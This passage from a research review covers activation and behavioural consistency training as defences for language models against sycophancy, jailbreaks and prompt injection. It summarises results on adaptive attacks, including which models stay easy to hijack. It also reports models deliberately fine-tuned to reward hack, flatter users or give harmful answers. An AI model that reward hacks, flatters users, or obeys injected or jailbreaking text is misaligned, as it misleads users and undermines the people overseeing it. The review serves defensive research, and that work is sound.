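Both methods train the model on its own current outputs or activations. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash instead on sycophancy answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%.

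ACT and BCT appear to work differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the distance between its activations for plain and altered prompts grew, even as the model became less sycophantic. ACT reduced the distance but hardly changed the BCT loss. As with image classifiers, a model does not need similar activations to give the right output. Using both losses on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about the same results as BCT alone, possibly because ACT's loss had a very small weight.

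### Reasoning models under adaptive attack

The jailbreaks in that comparison were fixed in advance. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) repeated the comparison on five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It added attackers trained against each defended model and also tested prompt injection, in which text the model is supposed to process contains instructions. ACT's loss covered only about six tokens just before the model begins to reason.

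The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. The last column gives MMLU accuracy after the jailbreak training. Each cell again lists results for the undefended model, ACT and BCT, in that order.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive jailbreaks | Adaptive prompt injection | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 4.5 / 0.0 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 100.0 / 37.0 / 57.4 | 83.1 / 75.2 / 80.7 |
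| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 | 100 / 0 / 30 | 96.3 / 59.3 / 94.4 | 80.3 / 75.0 / 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 2.4 / 51.0 | 100 / 14 / 36 | 100.0 / 63.0 / 80.6 | 60.9 / 57.4 / 58.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 / 11.2 / 14.3 | 88 / 33 / 57 | 100.0 / 96.3 / 98.1 | 69.6 / 66.9 / 69.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 97 / 0 / 15 | 90.9 / 49.5 / 42.6 | 75.9 / 70.1 / 73.5 |

Here ACT was better than BCT against adaptive jailbreaks on four models and equal on the fifth. Irpan and colleagues found the reverse with fixed jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues suggest that refusal is settled before the reasoning starts in ACT models, but depends on a particular course of reasoning in BCT models. In support, ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time when the reasoning before the answer favoured complying, while most BCT models often complied. The studies also differ in models, training data and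 loss terms, so the type of attack may not explain the whole reversal.

ACT cost more in general ability. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT.

Prompt injection was much harder to stop. Neither method protected Gemma-4-E4B, and ACT failed in more than a third of cases on every other model. A model can also resist an injection without doing the user's task. GPT-OSS-20B with ACT resisted all eight attempts in 63.0% of cases, but only 39.8% of cases had at least one attempt in which it completed the task without being hijacked, so in at least 23% of cases it resisted every attempt and never completed the task. With BCT, the same model was easier to hijack but completed the task in 68.5% of cases by the same measure.

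The adaptive results are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 36% of cases, while fixed jailbreaks succeeded in 51.0%, so the adaptive attacker had not found the model's weakest points. Shah and colleagues did not test gradient-based attacks, which are the standard test for image classifiers.

### When consistency entrenches bad behaviour

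ACT and BCT assume that the model behaves well on the plain prompt. Irpan and colleagues ensured this in the jailbreak experiments by keeping only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the altered one. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied what happens when the model already has a problem.

Africa and Mani fine-tuned seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 models. Some exploited flaws in how a task was scored (reward hacking). Others gave broadly harmful answers after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice (emergent misalignment). A third group relied on irrelevant words in restaurant reviews (spurious correlation), and the last confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems (sycophancy). They then applied seven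 kinds of consistency training and measured the misbehaviour again.

| Misbehaviour | ACT, runs that improved | ACT, mean change | BCT, runs that improved | BCT, mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% | −55.2 points | 95% | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.2 points | 95% | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | 30% | +9.5 points | 70% | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 10% | +18.8 points | 35% | +10.0 points |

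ACT was very effective against reward hacking and emergent misalignment but made sycophancy worse in nine runs out of ten. BCT's effect on sycophancy could be due to chance. (The table in the paper gives 20 runs for each of the eight combinations, but the text counts only 80 runs for the two methods together.)

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies between situations and strengthens stable behaviour. As evidence, they compared the answers that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model gave to the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where they followed a rigid pattern of praise and agreement.

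They attribute the difference between their result and that of Irpan and colleagues to the starting model. A normal model's answers to plain prompts are usually not sycophantic, so copying them helps. Their own models were already sycophantic, and they say that the answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic too. This explanation fits their example of a training pair poorly, because the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and offers no answer for the model to agree with. Sorting the runs by how often the plain answers were sycophantic would test the explanation.

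The danger appears to be smaller when consistency training comes after instruction tuning rather than before it. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base versions and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned ones.

The average score on StrongREJECT, which scores compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 after it, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Any fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a control with the same amount of ordinary training would be needed to show that the consistency objective caused the increase.

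Africa and Mani induced all four faults artificially and relied on language models to judge many of the answers. They ran only one seed for each 70-billion-parameter model and did not test for deliberate deception. Their results are a good reason to recheck a model after consistency training, but they don't show how likely the training is to harm an ordinary model.

### How far the analogy holds

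FARE solves essentially the same problem as adversarial training for image classifiers, searching at every step for the worst image within a perturbation budget. ACT instead uses a list of altered prompts prepared before training, with no limit on the amount of added text. It is therefore closer to training on augmented data, and its loss does not specifically target the most damaging prompt.

Without a perturbation budget, testers cannot use some of the usual checks, such as raising $\varepsilon$ to the point where accuracy must reach zero. The claim that a model is "robust to jailbreaks" is meaningful only relative to the attackers who tried to break it.

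The larger difference is that added text can change the correct answer, whereas a change of 8/255 per pixel almost never changes an image's correct label. In one of Africa and Mani's altered prompts, the user asks what to do with an emergency fund and adds that they will accept significant risks for higher returns. A financial adviser should take that into account, yet the training teaches the model to answer as if the user had not said it. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that their tests for this were not exhaustive.

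ACT also lacks the classification loss that corrects an image classifier when its clean prediction is wrong. FARE lacks this loss too, but the frozen CLIP encoder's errors in placing some images are known, whereas a language model's faults on plain prompts may be what a developer hopes to remove.

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a closer counterpart to adversarial training for language models. It searches for damaging perturbations of the model's internal activations and trains against them. Adding such a search to ACT would restore adversarial training's inner maximisation, and the search could be bounded because activations, unlike words, can be changed by a limited amount.
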